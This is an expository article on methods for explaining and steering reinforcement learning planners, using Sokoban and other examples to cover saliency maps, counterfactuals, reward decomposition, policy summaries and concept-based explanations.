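# Explaining and steering the decisions of reinforcement learning planners

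## What a reinforcement learning planner is, and what it means to inspect and steer one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts its behaviour towards actions that lead to a higher total score. A planner is an agent that chooses its actions by forming a sequence of future actions, such as a route through a city or the moves that solve a puzzle. Some planners output that sequence for a person to read, while in others it exists only as a pattern of numbers inside a neural network.

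When a planner advises a person instead of acting by itself, it outputs a course of action, which is a complete plan with steps and the conditions attached to them. A course of action for a supply convoy might list the roads in order and add that the convoy takes the ford if the bridge is closed. The officer who has to approve the plan will want to know why it avoids the main road, and may want it changed. Inspecting a planner means finding out what it plans to do and why, and steering it means changing what it does without retraining it from scratch.

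### Sokoban

Much of the research on learned planning uses Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle video game from the early 1980s. The player walks around a warehouse and has to push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so some pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner can never be moved, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. In general, the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known fast method solves every level.

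Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The usual rewards are 10 points for completing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and a small penalty for every step. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) followed this scheme in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*.

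### States, actions and values

Researchers describe tasks like this as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. In Sokoban, a state is the positions of the walls, targets, boxes and player. The actions are moves in the four directions, and the transitions are deterministic. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$.

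The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. If two routes are equally safe, the shorter one is therefore worth slightly more.

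Two functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s] \qquad\qquad Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0 \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a]$$

$V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$. $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have picked, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The Q-function of the best possible policy, $Q^*$, satisfies the Bellman equation:

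$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

An agent that has $Q^*$ needs no further foresight. In each state it simply takes the action with the highest value.

Agents can approximate $Q^*$ from experience, without knowing $p$ or $R$. In the method called Q-learning, the agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step, with a learning rate $\alpha$:

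$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

Over many games, the low value of a trapped position spreads backwards, one state at a time, to the push that caused the trap. The updates pass back only this value, with no record of what the trap was, and much of the difficulty of explaining such agents comes from this.

All of this assumes the agent receives the state. Often it receives only an observation, which may be partial or noisy, and the problem is then a partially observable MDP. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees a door, but many places may have a door that looks the same, and each may call for a different action. The distinction between state and observation matters even when the agent can see everything. A Sokoban board can reach the agent as an image or, as in the experiments of Bush and colleagues, as a symbolic grid with seven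 numbers per square that encode what is there. The state is the same in both cases, but only the symbolic grid comes with its objects already separated.

### Planning with a model and without one

A model-based agent has an explicit model, given or learned, that predicts the results of actions. A learned model is called a world model. A model-free agent has no such model and learns its policy or values directly from experience, as in Q-learning.

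An agent with a model can plan by tree search. It applies every possible action to the present state in the model, then every possible action to each of the resulting states, and so on to some depth. It adds up the rewards along each path, adds the estimated value of the final state, and takes the first action of the best path. Searching every path soon becomes impractical, since four directions over 20 moves already make about a trillion sequences. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree selectively instead. Each simulation starts at the present state and moves down the tree, repeatedly picking an action that has either a high average value so far or few previous visits. At the bottom it adds a new state, estimates that state's value, and uses the estimate to update the average value of each action along the path. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, searches like this using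 the known rules of the game, with a neural network to estimate values and suggest moves. MuZero learns its model as well. A programmer can at least print such a tree and see which sequences of actions the search examined, although the states in MuZero's tree are learned vectors rather than board positions.

A model-free network can also contain a plan that isn't directly visible. Guez and colleagues trained a network with no model or search procedure that solved 99% of its Sokoban test levels, and it solved more of the difficult ones when they gave it extra computation before the first move. They counted this as planning based on its behaviour alone. Bush and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an agent to form sequences of potential future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence how it acts. They found that a network of this kind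 meets the definition, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces much of the mechanism.

### A short route and a long one

In an invented level with two boxes, A and B, box A is one square above the bottom wall and the player is directly above it. Box B is already against the bottom wall. One target is in the bottom right corner and the other is higher up.

Box A has a short route to the corner. The player pushes it down against the wall, walks round it and slides it in, five moves in all. The long route leads to the upper target: the player steps left, goes round beneath A, and pushes it up and then across, which takes 11 moves. The player then returns for box B and slides it into the corner, completing the level on move 23. With $\gamma = 0.99$, and leaving out the small penalty per step, the values of the two first moves are:

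$$Q(s, \text{down}) = 0.99^{4} \times 1 \approx 0.96$$

$$Q(s, \text{left}) = 0.99^{10} \times 1 + 0.99^{22} \times 11 \approx 9.72$$

The agent goes left, away from a box that was five moves from a target. An observer who asks why is given the scores of the two routes, 9.72 against 0.96. These show which route is better and by how much, but not the reason, which is that box B can only slide along the bottom wall, so the corner is the only target it can reach. Once box A touches that wall, both boxes need the same target and the level can't be completed.

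The sums above are easy to explain because the layout was given with them. A trained network outputs only the two values, and they are estimates. A network that had only learned not to push boxes against the bottom wall might output similar values, and would still do so in a level with no box B, where the short route is the right one. The values alone therefore don't show whether a network is looking ahead or using a shortcut, which is a rule that earns reward in training by relying on a cue other than the intended one.

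### What people ask of a planner

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list the questions that a planner's users ask, starting with "why did you do that?". They reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer because the user already knows that. They also reject bare heuristic values, such as "9.72 against 0.96". A proper answer may have to link an action to a much later one. In their example from electricity supply, a planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network will have no room for the change by the evening peak.

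When people ask why a planner chose an action, they often want to know why it didn't choose another one that they have in mind but haven't mentioned. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that people who know a domain well tend to ask this kind of local, contrastive question more than general questions about how the planner works. Fox and colleagues propose running the plan up to the disputed point, inserting the person's action, planning again from there and comparing the results. However, the planner may undo the inserted action and carry on as before, and forbidding it to return to the same state may only delay this by a few steps. The comparison works well in the Sokoban level because a push against the wall cannot be undone, and the new plan visibly fails.

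People also ask what comes next, and answering that requires the whole plan, not just the next action. They also ask what would change the planner's choice. For problems with no solution, *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) lists a version of this, the question of what would have to be different in the current state for a plan to exist. In the Sokoban level, removing box B would change the choice. Without it, filling either target completes the level, and the short route is worth about 10.57 and the long one 9.95, so the agent should push down.

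A person may also demand that the planner do it their way. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats this as nearly the same request as "why not that?" In both cases, the person's alternative becomes a constraint, and the planner returns the best plan it can find that obeys it. The method requires the person and the planner to share names for actions and objects. It also compares plans without examining the process that produced them, so it cannot explain how the planner arrived at its choice.

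### Kinds of explanation

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024. It finds no agreed way of sorting them but sets out two common distinctions. The first is between local explanations, which account for one choice of action, such as the step to the left, and global explanations, which describe the whole policy ("it keeps boxes off walls unless a target lies along them"). The second is between post-hoc explanations, which come after training for a policy that nobody designed to be readable, and built-in explanations, which the survey calls intrinsic. A built-in explanation is the policy itself in a form that people can follow, such as a set of rules or a decision tree.

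Saulières also divides methods by whether they explain the policy, a single action, or a sequence of interactions between agent and environment. The survey's tables hold 176 entries for methods that explain policies and only 13 for methods that explain sequences. This gap matters for planners because they work with sequences.

### What inspecting and steering require

To inspect a planner, a person needs access to at least its outputs, and for some methods to the numbers inside the network, as well as terms for describing what they find. They also need a way to check faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what actually produces the policy's choices. For example, the explanation "It went left because box B needs the corner" can be tested by removing B and seeing whether the planner now pushes down. If it still goes left, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

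To steer a planner, an operator has to change something (the input, the goal, a number inside the network or the final output) and have a fair idea of what the change will do to the rest of the plan. Forcing a single action is easy, but if the operator overrides the step to the left and makes the player push down, the level becomes unsolvable. Getting a good plan that follows the operator's instruction is much harder, because the planner has to search again from a new position or cope with situations that its own policy would have avoided.

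A policy is harder to inspect when its input is raw, meaning unlabelled sensor values such as pixels. Nothing in the input is marked as a box or a wall, so an explanation must first establish which patterns the policy treats as objects. The policy is also harder to steer, because a person can't carry out an instruction such as "keep that box off the wall" by finding and changing a single number.

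Researchers have taken five broad approaches to these problems:

- Explain the finished planner from outside, by studying how its choices vary with its inputs and what happens after each alternative.
- Explain its decisions in the user's own terms, by translating them into concepts that the user already has, such as a blocked corridor.
- Build the planner from parts that people can read, so that its rules or named concepts produce the decision and explain it too.
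- Find the plan or the goal inside the network and edit it there, so that the planner's behaviour changes to match.
- Leave the network unexplained and limit or guide what comes out of it, for example with a shield, a component that blocks actions judged unsafe before the planner can carry them out.

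## Explaining a finished planner from outside

The first argument for explaining a planner with a separate tool is that the planner stays unchanged, so its performance doesn't drop. In many tasks the highest-scoring planners are large neural networks, and a team that has trained a good one has little reason to replace it with a weaker system that is easier to interpret. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, points out that some problems may need a flexible function that nobody can interpret.

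Separate tools can also explain the same planner differently to different audiences. An engineer debugging the convoy planner may want to know which part of the map image drives a choice. The officer who has to approve the route wants a comparison of two roads, and a buyer wants to see how the planner handles difficult situations. The team can also add a better tool later without retraining the planner.

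How much a method can explain about a finished planner from outside depends on the access it needs. Some methods work from recorded behaviour alone, while others need the network's weights. A few work only if the developers prepared for explanation before training, so nobody can add them to a finished planner. Several of the more informative methods have this problem.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of how much each part of the input affects the policy's output. People use it to find out what a planner is responding to at a given moment.

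The oldest version in reinforcement learning, from about 2016, uses gradients. For an input image $x$ and an output $f(x)$, the score of pixel $i$ is $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. This takes little compute but requires the network's weights. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found that gradient maps of agents playing Atari games were generally poor. They argued that this is because a gradient can point towards physically meaningless changes, which turn the frame into an image the game would never produce.

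They blurred one small region of the frame at a time instead, and measured how much the policy's output changed. The blurred frame is

$$I'_t = I_t + M_{ij} \odot (B_t - I_t)$$

where $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $B_t$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at position $(i,j)$ and fades towards 0 further away, so only the area around that position becomes blurry. The score of the position is

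$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\pi_u$ is the raw scores the network gives the actions before converting them into probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred. Suppose a network playing Pong gives "up" a raw score of 2.0 and "down" 0.5. If blurring the ball changes these to 1.0 and 1.5, the ball's position scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$. If blurring an empty corner changes them to 1.9 and 0.6, the corner scores 0.01. The tool must run the network once for every position, so Greydanus and colleagues tested only every fifth pixel in each direction. The tool needs the network's raw scores and a way to feed in altered frames, but no gradients.

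Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers had assumed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. The maps showed high scores on the agent's paddle and very low ones on the approaching ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that works because the game is deterministic. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) lists this conclusion among those that nobody had tested by experiment.

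In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the brick wall with the ball. In a second map, made for the network's value estimate, the far left of the wall suddenly became salient and stayed so for the next 70 frames, while the agent dug there. This is about as close as a saliency map comes to showing a plan. It marks a place that matters for the future but doesn't show the order of the moves.

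A third version works with whole objects. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) paints over one object at a time in the background colour, which gives a new state $s_o$, and computes

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

A positive $w$ means the object raises the value of the action, and a negative $w$ means it lowers it. This version needs Q-values and a program that detects objects, and it takes more computation as the number of objects grows. The signs can also help reveal errors. According to *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020), removing a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man should lower the Q-value, and removing a dangerous ghost should raise it. If a map shows the opposite, something is wrong with either the agent or the masking.

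Object saliency can still miss the reason for a choice. In the Sokoban level with boxes A and B, the agent steps left because box B needs the corner. The step left is worth 9.72 with box B present and 9.95 without it, so box B scores only −0.23 for that action. The rejected action, the push down, is worth 0.96 with box B and 10.57 without it, so box B scores −9.61. Someone who looks only at the map for the chosen action would conclude that box B hardly matters, although it is the whole reason for the choice. The blur score covers all actions at once and would probably register box B, but because it squares the changes, it wouldn't show which action box B makes worse.

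### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different result. The change can be to the situation ("without box B, the agent would have pushed down") or to the actions ("with slightly less insulin at noon, the patient's blood sugar would have stayed in range").

Both kinds have earlier versions for discrete actions, such as moves in a game. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, trace the first to work by Olson and colleagues in 2021, who looked for minimal changes to Atari images that would alter the agent's action. Tsirtsis and colleagues, in the same year, searched for a better sequence of actions that differed from the original in at most $k$ places. Counting differences makes little sense when an action is a quantity, since almost every alternative insulin dose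 differs at least slightly from the original. Dong and colleagues therefore measure how far the doses move:

$$D = \sum_{j} \frac{|d'_j - d_j|}{\delta + |d_j|}$$

Here $d_j$ is the original dose at step $j$, $d'_j$ is its replacement, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Changing a dose from 0.10 to 0.12 units adds about 0.2 to the distance. The aim is to find the sequence with the smallest $D$ among those that earn a higher total reward than the original.

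In one example, a controller sets an insulin dose every three minutes for an hour. The total reward is higher the longer the patient's glucose stays within the target range, and the original doses score 12.8. An alternative sequence of doses scores 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, an average change of about 6% per dose. It also follows a fixed medical rule to inject 0.03 units whenever glucose falls below 100 mg/dL. The distance measure divides each change by the original dose, so changes to very small doses count heavily and the method will tend to adjust the large ones.

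To find such alternatives, Dong and colleagues train a second policy in a simulator. It earns the usual reward minus a penalty, $\lambda D$, applied only at the end of each sequence. Where a fixed rule applies, the simulator follows the rule, then returns control to the policy. The method needs recorded sequences and a simulator but no access to the original network, so it works with any planner whose task can be simulated.

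In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the method found a better alternative for 81% of test sequences. Running the original policy again, with ten attempts per sequence, did so for 61%. When a rule forced the engines off in some states, the figure fell to 31%. The test set had only 12 sequences. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) adds that the single penalty at the end gives the second policy little feedback to learn from, especially in long tasks.

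These alternatives explain little about why the original controller chose the doses it did, because they come from a newly trained policy. They show what would have worked better, which a doctor may find useful. Olson's kind of counterfactual, which changes the situation until the planner itself acts differently, comes closer to explaining the original choices.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition takes a bare comparison of totals, such as 23 for the convoy's detour against 18 for the main road, and splits it into named parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, were the first to study it as a way of explaining decisions. The designers divide the reward into types $c$, and the agent learns a separate Q-function for each. These add up to the full Q-function, and subtracting them shows how two actions compare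 on each type:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad \Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

With invented numbers, the convoy's choice might look like this:

| Reward type | Detour | Main road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Risk of attack | −2 | −11 | +9 |
| Congestion | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Vehicle damage | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Driving time | −12 | −5 | −7 |
| Fuel | −8 | −5 | −3 |
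| Total | 23 | 18 | +5 |

The officer can now see that the planner chose a longer and more expensive drive to lower the risk of attack. Such a table becomes hard to read when there are many reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation. The detour's disadvantages add up to 10. Its largest advantage, the lower risk of attack, is only 9, but adding the advantage in congestion brings the total to 13, so the explanation includes these two and leaves out vehicle damage. It also includes just enough disadvantages to show that both advantages are needed. Without the congestion advantage, the total would be 9, and the disadvantages listed must exceed that. Driving time alone contributes 7, but driving time and fuel together contribute 10, so the explanation includes both.

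The components are useful only if they describe what the agent will actually do. An earlier method, HRA, trained each $Q_c$ as if the agent would later act for that one reward type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. One cell below the treasure, the HRA agent walked into a wall until the episode ended. The components showed why. Taking the treasure ends the episode, so the gold component was higher for waiting and collecting gold later. The treasure component for waiting still included the treasure, as if the agent would take it after the delay. The two values were based on different futures, and their sum was higher than anything the agent could achieve.

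In the corrected method, all components assume the same next action, the one that is best overall:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\right), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when the agent stores its values in a table, every component converges to its correct value under the standard conditions for Q-learning. Neural networks have no such guarantee, although in the grid world the learned components came very close to the true ones.

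In Lunar Lander, the components showed that shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, determined almost every choice, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. The totals had hidden this, and it would not have been noticed from the lander's behaviour because the lander landed safely.

Reward decomposition suits questions like "why this and not that?", but it requires the developers to split the reward before training. An operator could run a finished planner in a simulator and keep separate totals for each reward type, but those totals would measure the results of the planner's choices, which may differ from the values the network compared. The components also add up rewards over the whole future, so the officer can't tell from a difference of 9 for risk of attack where on the main road the danger lies.

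### Policy summaries

Saliency maps and reward decomposition explain one decision at a time. Someone deciding whether to rely on a planner needs a broader view. A policy summary provides one through a short selection of clips that show how the planner acts when its choice matters, so the viewer doesn't have to watch hours of uneventful operation.

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose the clips by the importance of a state, which they define as the gap between the best and the worst action:

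$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The first move in the Sokoban level has an importance of at least $9.72 - 0.96 = 8.76$, because a single push can make the level unsolvable. In an empty corridor, where a wrong step wastes only a little time, the importance might be 0.2. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and computes the importance of every state the agent passes through. If a state is more important than the least important one in the summary, the algorithm replaces that one with the new state and the steps just before and after it. Amir and Amir ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips of 40 steps each. Participants who saw these clips were better at picking the stronger of two agents.

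The most important states are often similar, so a summary of them might show five narrow escapes from the same ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replacing that one only if the new state is more important. Different situations can then stay in the summary even if they are less important.

Amir and Amir discuss weaknesses of the score. When many actions are possible, one is nearly always terrible, so the gap is large even where no sensible agent would be at risk. More seriously, the score relies on the agent's own values. A Sokoban agent that had never learned about corners would give similar values to a safe push and a fatal one, so the summary would probably leave out the moments a buyer most needs to see.

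Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, avoid using the agent's values. They make summaries for a person who supervises an agent, such as a self-driving car, and has to decide when to take over. One of their three scores trains a simple classifier to predict the agent's actions from the summary alone, and then tests it on situations that the summary doesn't contain:

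$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|\tilde D|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tilde D} \log P_f(a \mid s)$$

Here $\tilde D$ is a held-out set of recorded situations and actions, and $P_f(a \mid s)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the action the agent took. The best summary is the one from which the classifier learns to predict the agent's actions best. There are too many possible selections to test them all, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines the best ones found so far. The method needs only recorded behaviour, which makes it one of the easiest to add to a finished planner.

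Menkes and colleagues note that a summary which tries to reproduce a car's whole policy may waste space on odd lane changes on an empty road, which are common but irrelevant to a supervisor. The classifier score seems to have the same flaw, because it averages over all the recorded situations. Their other scores, one of which favours situations with uncertain outcomes, might do better, but they tested only the classifier score with people in the takeover task.

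### What the planner expected to see

An agent with a world model can predict what would have happened if it had taken the action a user expected, but this doesn't explain why it didn't take that action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) generates a picture of how the world would have had to look for the agent to take it.

Singh and colleagues' agent uses DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains the agent's policy inside it. The ordinary world model predicts forwards, estimating $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model that estimates $\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, the probability of an earlier state given the action and its result. It learns from the same recorded experience, played backwards and without the rewards. For each explanation, the forward model first predicts what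 the user's action would have led to. The reverse model then works back from that result to an earlier state in which the action would have been normal, and a decoder turns this state into an image.

In their test environment, a robot in a two-dimensional game world makes coffee from fictional ingredients such as lava. The researchers trained it in a fixed layout, so that it learned where everything was, and then moved, blocked or removed an object. When the robot went wrong, the generated image showed the scene as the robot had learned to expect it. A user could compare this image with the real scene, spot the difference and put the object back. People who can't retrain a planner could therefore steer it by rearranging its surroundings, although Singh and colleagues studied only whether people could find the cause of the failure.

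The reverse model has to train alongside the agent, so the method doesn't suit a finished planner, let alone a model-free one. It is also reliable only for situations close to those the agent met in training. Its explanations may not be faithful to the policy either, because the reverse model learns which situations usually came before an action, and the procedure that Singh and colleagues describe doesn't test whether the policy picks the expected action in the generated situation. That test would be easy to add, and without it the image is a plausible guess about the policy.

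### A navigation planner that explains and corrects its choices

Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, built a planner whose explanations can also change what it does. A robot has to reach a goal in a building that it has only partly seen. Its options are the frontiers of its map, the places where explored space borders on unexplored space. For each frontier, a neural network looks at a camera image and estimates three quantities:

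- $P_S$, the chance that the route beyond the frontier leads to the goal
- $R_S$, the expected remaining cost if it does
- $R_E$, the expected cost of exploring it and turning back if it doesn't

The planner combines them with the known travel distance $D$ to the frontier. $Q$ here is an expected cost, so lower is better:

$$Q = D + P_S R_S + (1 - P_S)\left[R_E + \min_{a'} Q'(a')\right]$$

The last term is the cost of the best remaining option after a dead end. Suppose, for simplicity, that this is always 60 metres. Corridor A is 10 metres away, with $P_S = 0.8$, $R_S = 30$ and $R_E = 20$, so its expected cost is $10 + 24 + 0.2 \times 80 = 50$. Corridor B is 5 metres away, with $P_S = 0.3$, $R_S = 25$ and $R_E = 15$, so its expected cost is $5 + 7.5 + 0.7 \times 75 = 65$. The robot picks A. If a person asks why it didn't pick B, the planner can work out what would have changed its choice.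 It can explain that the robot estimated B's chance of success at 30%, and that B's expected cost would have fallen below 50 only if that estimate had been above 60%.

Stein's method finds such changes by adjusting the network's weights in small steps until the planner would choose the person's option instead. It then reports how the estimates changed. To keep the explanation short, the method bases the adjustment on only the estimates that matter most, typically four. Because the explanation is itself a change to the network, a person who agrees with it can keep the new weights.

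Stein tested this on the 50 trials in which the planner did worst compared with a simple rule that treats all unseen space as empty. A program that knew the full map took the place of the person. Without correction, the robot travelled 124 units on average. One correction per trial, based on four estimates, reduced this to 94, but the simple rule still did better, at 85. Over 1,000 ordinary trials in the same kind of building, the planner's routes were 9% shorter than the simple rule's.

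This is better evidence than most explanation methods provide, since a change that reliably alters behaviour must involve something the planner uses. But the estimates may not mean what their names suggest. Stein warns that a planner trained to perform well may learn to exaggerate some probabilities, because this stops it from overlooking good routes. A person who reads "80% chance of success" could then be misled, even though the planner does use that number to decide. It also remains unclear how the network gets from the camera image to the estimates.

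The planner is a borderline case for this approach because Stein chose its structure so that people could understand it and trained it with the same procedure that generates the explanations. The method therefore can't be transferred to an ordinary network that outputs only actions.

### Patterns across many episodes

Some problems only show up across many decisions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that answers 10% of all requests with the same song, "The Final Countdown". Each time, the song may be a reasonable choice, so explaining one recommendation doesn't show why the system picks the song so often.

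Their proposal is to turn such a pattern into a number. A behaviour measure is any function $m(\pi)$ that takes a policy and returns a single value, which is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. For a car that follows others too closely, they suggest

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\left[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed set of observations in which another car is close ahead. If the policy brakes with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three such observations, the measure is 0.8. "Why does the car tailgate?" then becomes "why is $m(\pi)$ high?", which is a question that existing tools can handle with small changes. Rachum and colleagues describe three:

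- **Data attribution** measures how much each piece of training experience pushed $m(\pi)$ up or down, and so traces the habit to its origin.
- **Shapley values**, a way of dividing credit fairly among several contributors, show how much each input, such as the distance to the car ahead, contributes to the habit.
- **A counterfactual policy** is the smallest change to the policy that would bring $m(\pi)$ down to a chosen level. It might show that the car needs to brake more when another car is close ahead and can otherwise drive as before.

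All three methods need the policy's action probabilities for chosen observations. Data attribution also needs the network's gradients and the records of its training, which an outside user is unlikely to have. Rachum and colleagues implemented none of the three, so there is no evidence yet on how good the explanations would be.

The researchers built a driving simulator and used it to track an agent's tendency to crash during training. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right, and its survival rate rose from 4% to 85%. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra collisions. To measure the tendency to crash, the researchers picked six situations in which the agent's action had led to a collision two steps later. They acknowledge that there are many other ways to define this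 tendency.

The main difficulty is choosing the observations. If a measure of overtaking uses situations where the next car is 20 metres ahead, it will give a low score to a policy that overtakes just as often but waits until the gap is 10 metres. Overtaking also takes several actions in order (moving left, speeding up and moving back), and a good measure has to combine them all. Rachum and colleagues think existing techniques can solve this, but their own examples score each action separately. For a planner, the order of the actions is usually crucial. For example, a Sokoban agent that makes all the right pushes in the wrong order doesn't complete the level.

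## Explaining decisions in the user's own terms

Most of the tools described so far leave some translation to the user. A saliency map marks pixels, and the user has to work out that they belong to a box and why the box matters. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that the AI system should do this translation. They think it needs an interface made of symbols that its users already understand, such as "the switch is on" or "the bridge is closed", however it works internally. The system would give explanations and receive advice through this interface.

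The alternatives to communicating in symbols seem worse to Kambhampati and colleagues. People could learn to read the network's internal representations, or the two sides could exchange raw data such as images, videos and recorded movements. The researchers expect raw data to overwhelm people in complex tasks. An officer who wants the convoy to stay off bridges after dark can say so in one sentence, but might have to compare many pairs of example routes to convey the same rule without words. Kambhampati and colleagues leave open whether a planner needs symbols for its own reasoning, but they doubt that the abstractions a network develops for its own efficiency would match human ones.

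EXPAND, a system from the same research group, lets a trainer advise a learning agent through such an interface. The trainer tells the agent whether an action was good or bad and names the objects that mattered. An object detector finds those objects in the image, so the trainer doesn't have to mark them by hand, and the agent still learns from pixels.

Kambhampati and colleagues name three problems. The first is approximation, since a handful of symbols can capture only part of what a planner computes or what a person means by a piece of advice. The second is getting the vocabulary and linking each symbol to the states the user would apply it to. Existing object detectors can do this for everyday things, but specialised fields need labelled examples from experts, and the result will contain errors. The third is knowing when to extend the vocabulary. A system that can't express an explanation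 with its current concepts should detect this and ask the user for more, perhaps with a saliency map to show where to look. If the planner is better at the task than any person, the user may also lack the concept, and the system would have to teach it.

### Answering "why not my plan?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) presents a method that addresses parts of all three problems. It needs a simulator, or another model of the task that can show what an action leads to, but not the planner's network. One test level is a version of Sokoban with a single box and a switch on the floor. The player has to walk over the switch to turn it on before they can push the box, so the plan takes a detour to the switch. The user asks why the player doesn't walk straight to the box and push it. Researchers call such a proposed alternative a foil.

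1. Before anyone asks a question, users list the concepts they find relevant to the game. For each concept, the researchers train a classifier on examples of states where it is true and states where it is false.
2. The system runs the foil in the simulator and finds the first action that fails, which here is the push.
3. It lists the concepts that are false in that state. These might include "switch on", "wall to the left of the box" and "empty square above the player". Any of them could be the missing precondition, the thing that has to be true for the push to work.
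4. It takes random walks from states in the plan and the foil, and tries the push in the states it reaches. If the push works where there is no wall to the left of the box, then the wall isn't a precondition, and the system drops it from the list.
5. It reports a concept that remains, so the answer is that the push failed because the switch wasn't on. If nothing remains, the vocabulary lacks the right concept.

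Classifiers make mistakes, and a few random walks may miss the state that would rule a concept out. The system therefore gives each concept a probability of being a precondition and updates it as samples come in. A true precondition must hold every time the action works, while an irrelevant concept holds only as often as it does anywhere. Leaving out classifier errors, which the full method includes, each successful push in a state where the concept is true changes the probability from $P$ to

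$$P' = \frac{P}{P + f\,(1-P)}$$

where $f$ is the share of all states in which the concept is true. If a concept is true in 20% of states and starts at 0.5, one successful push raises it to 0.83 and three raise it to 0.99. A concept that is true in 99.9% of states would reach only 0.52 after a hundred successful pushes, because its presence is hardly evidence of anything.

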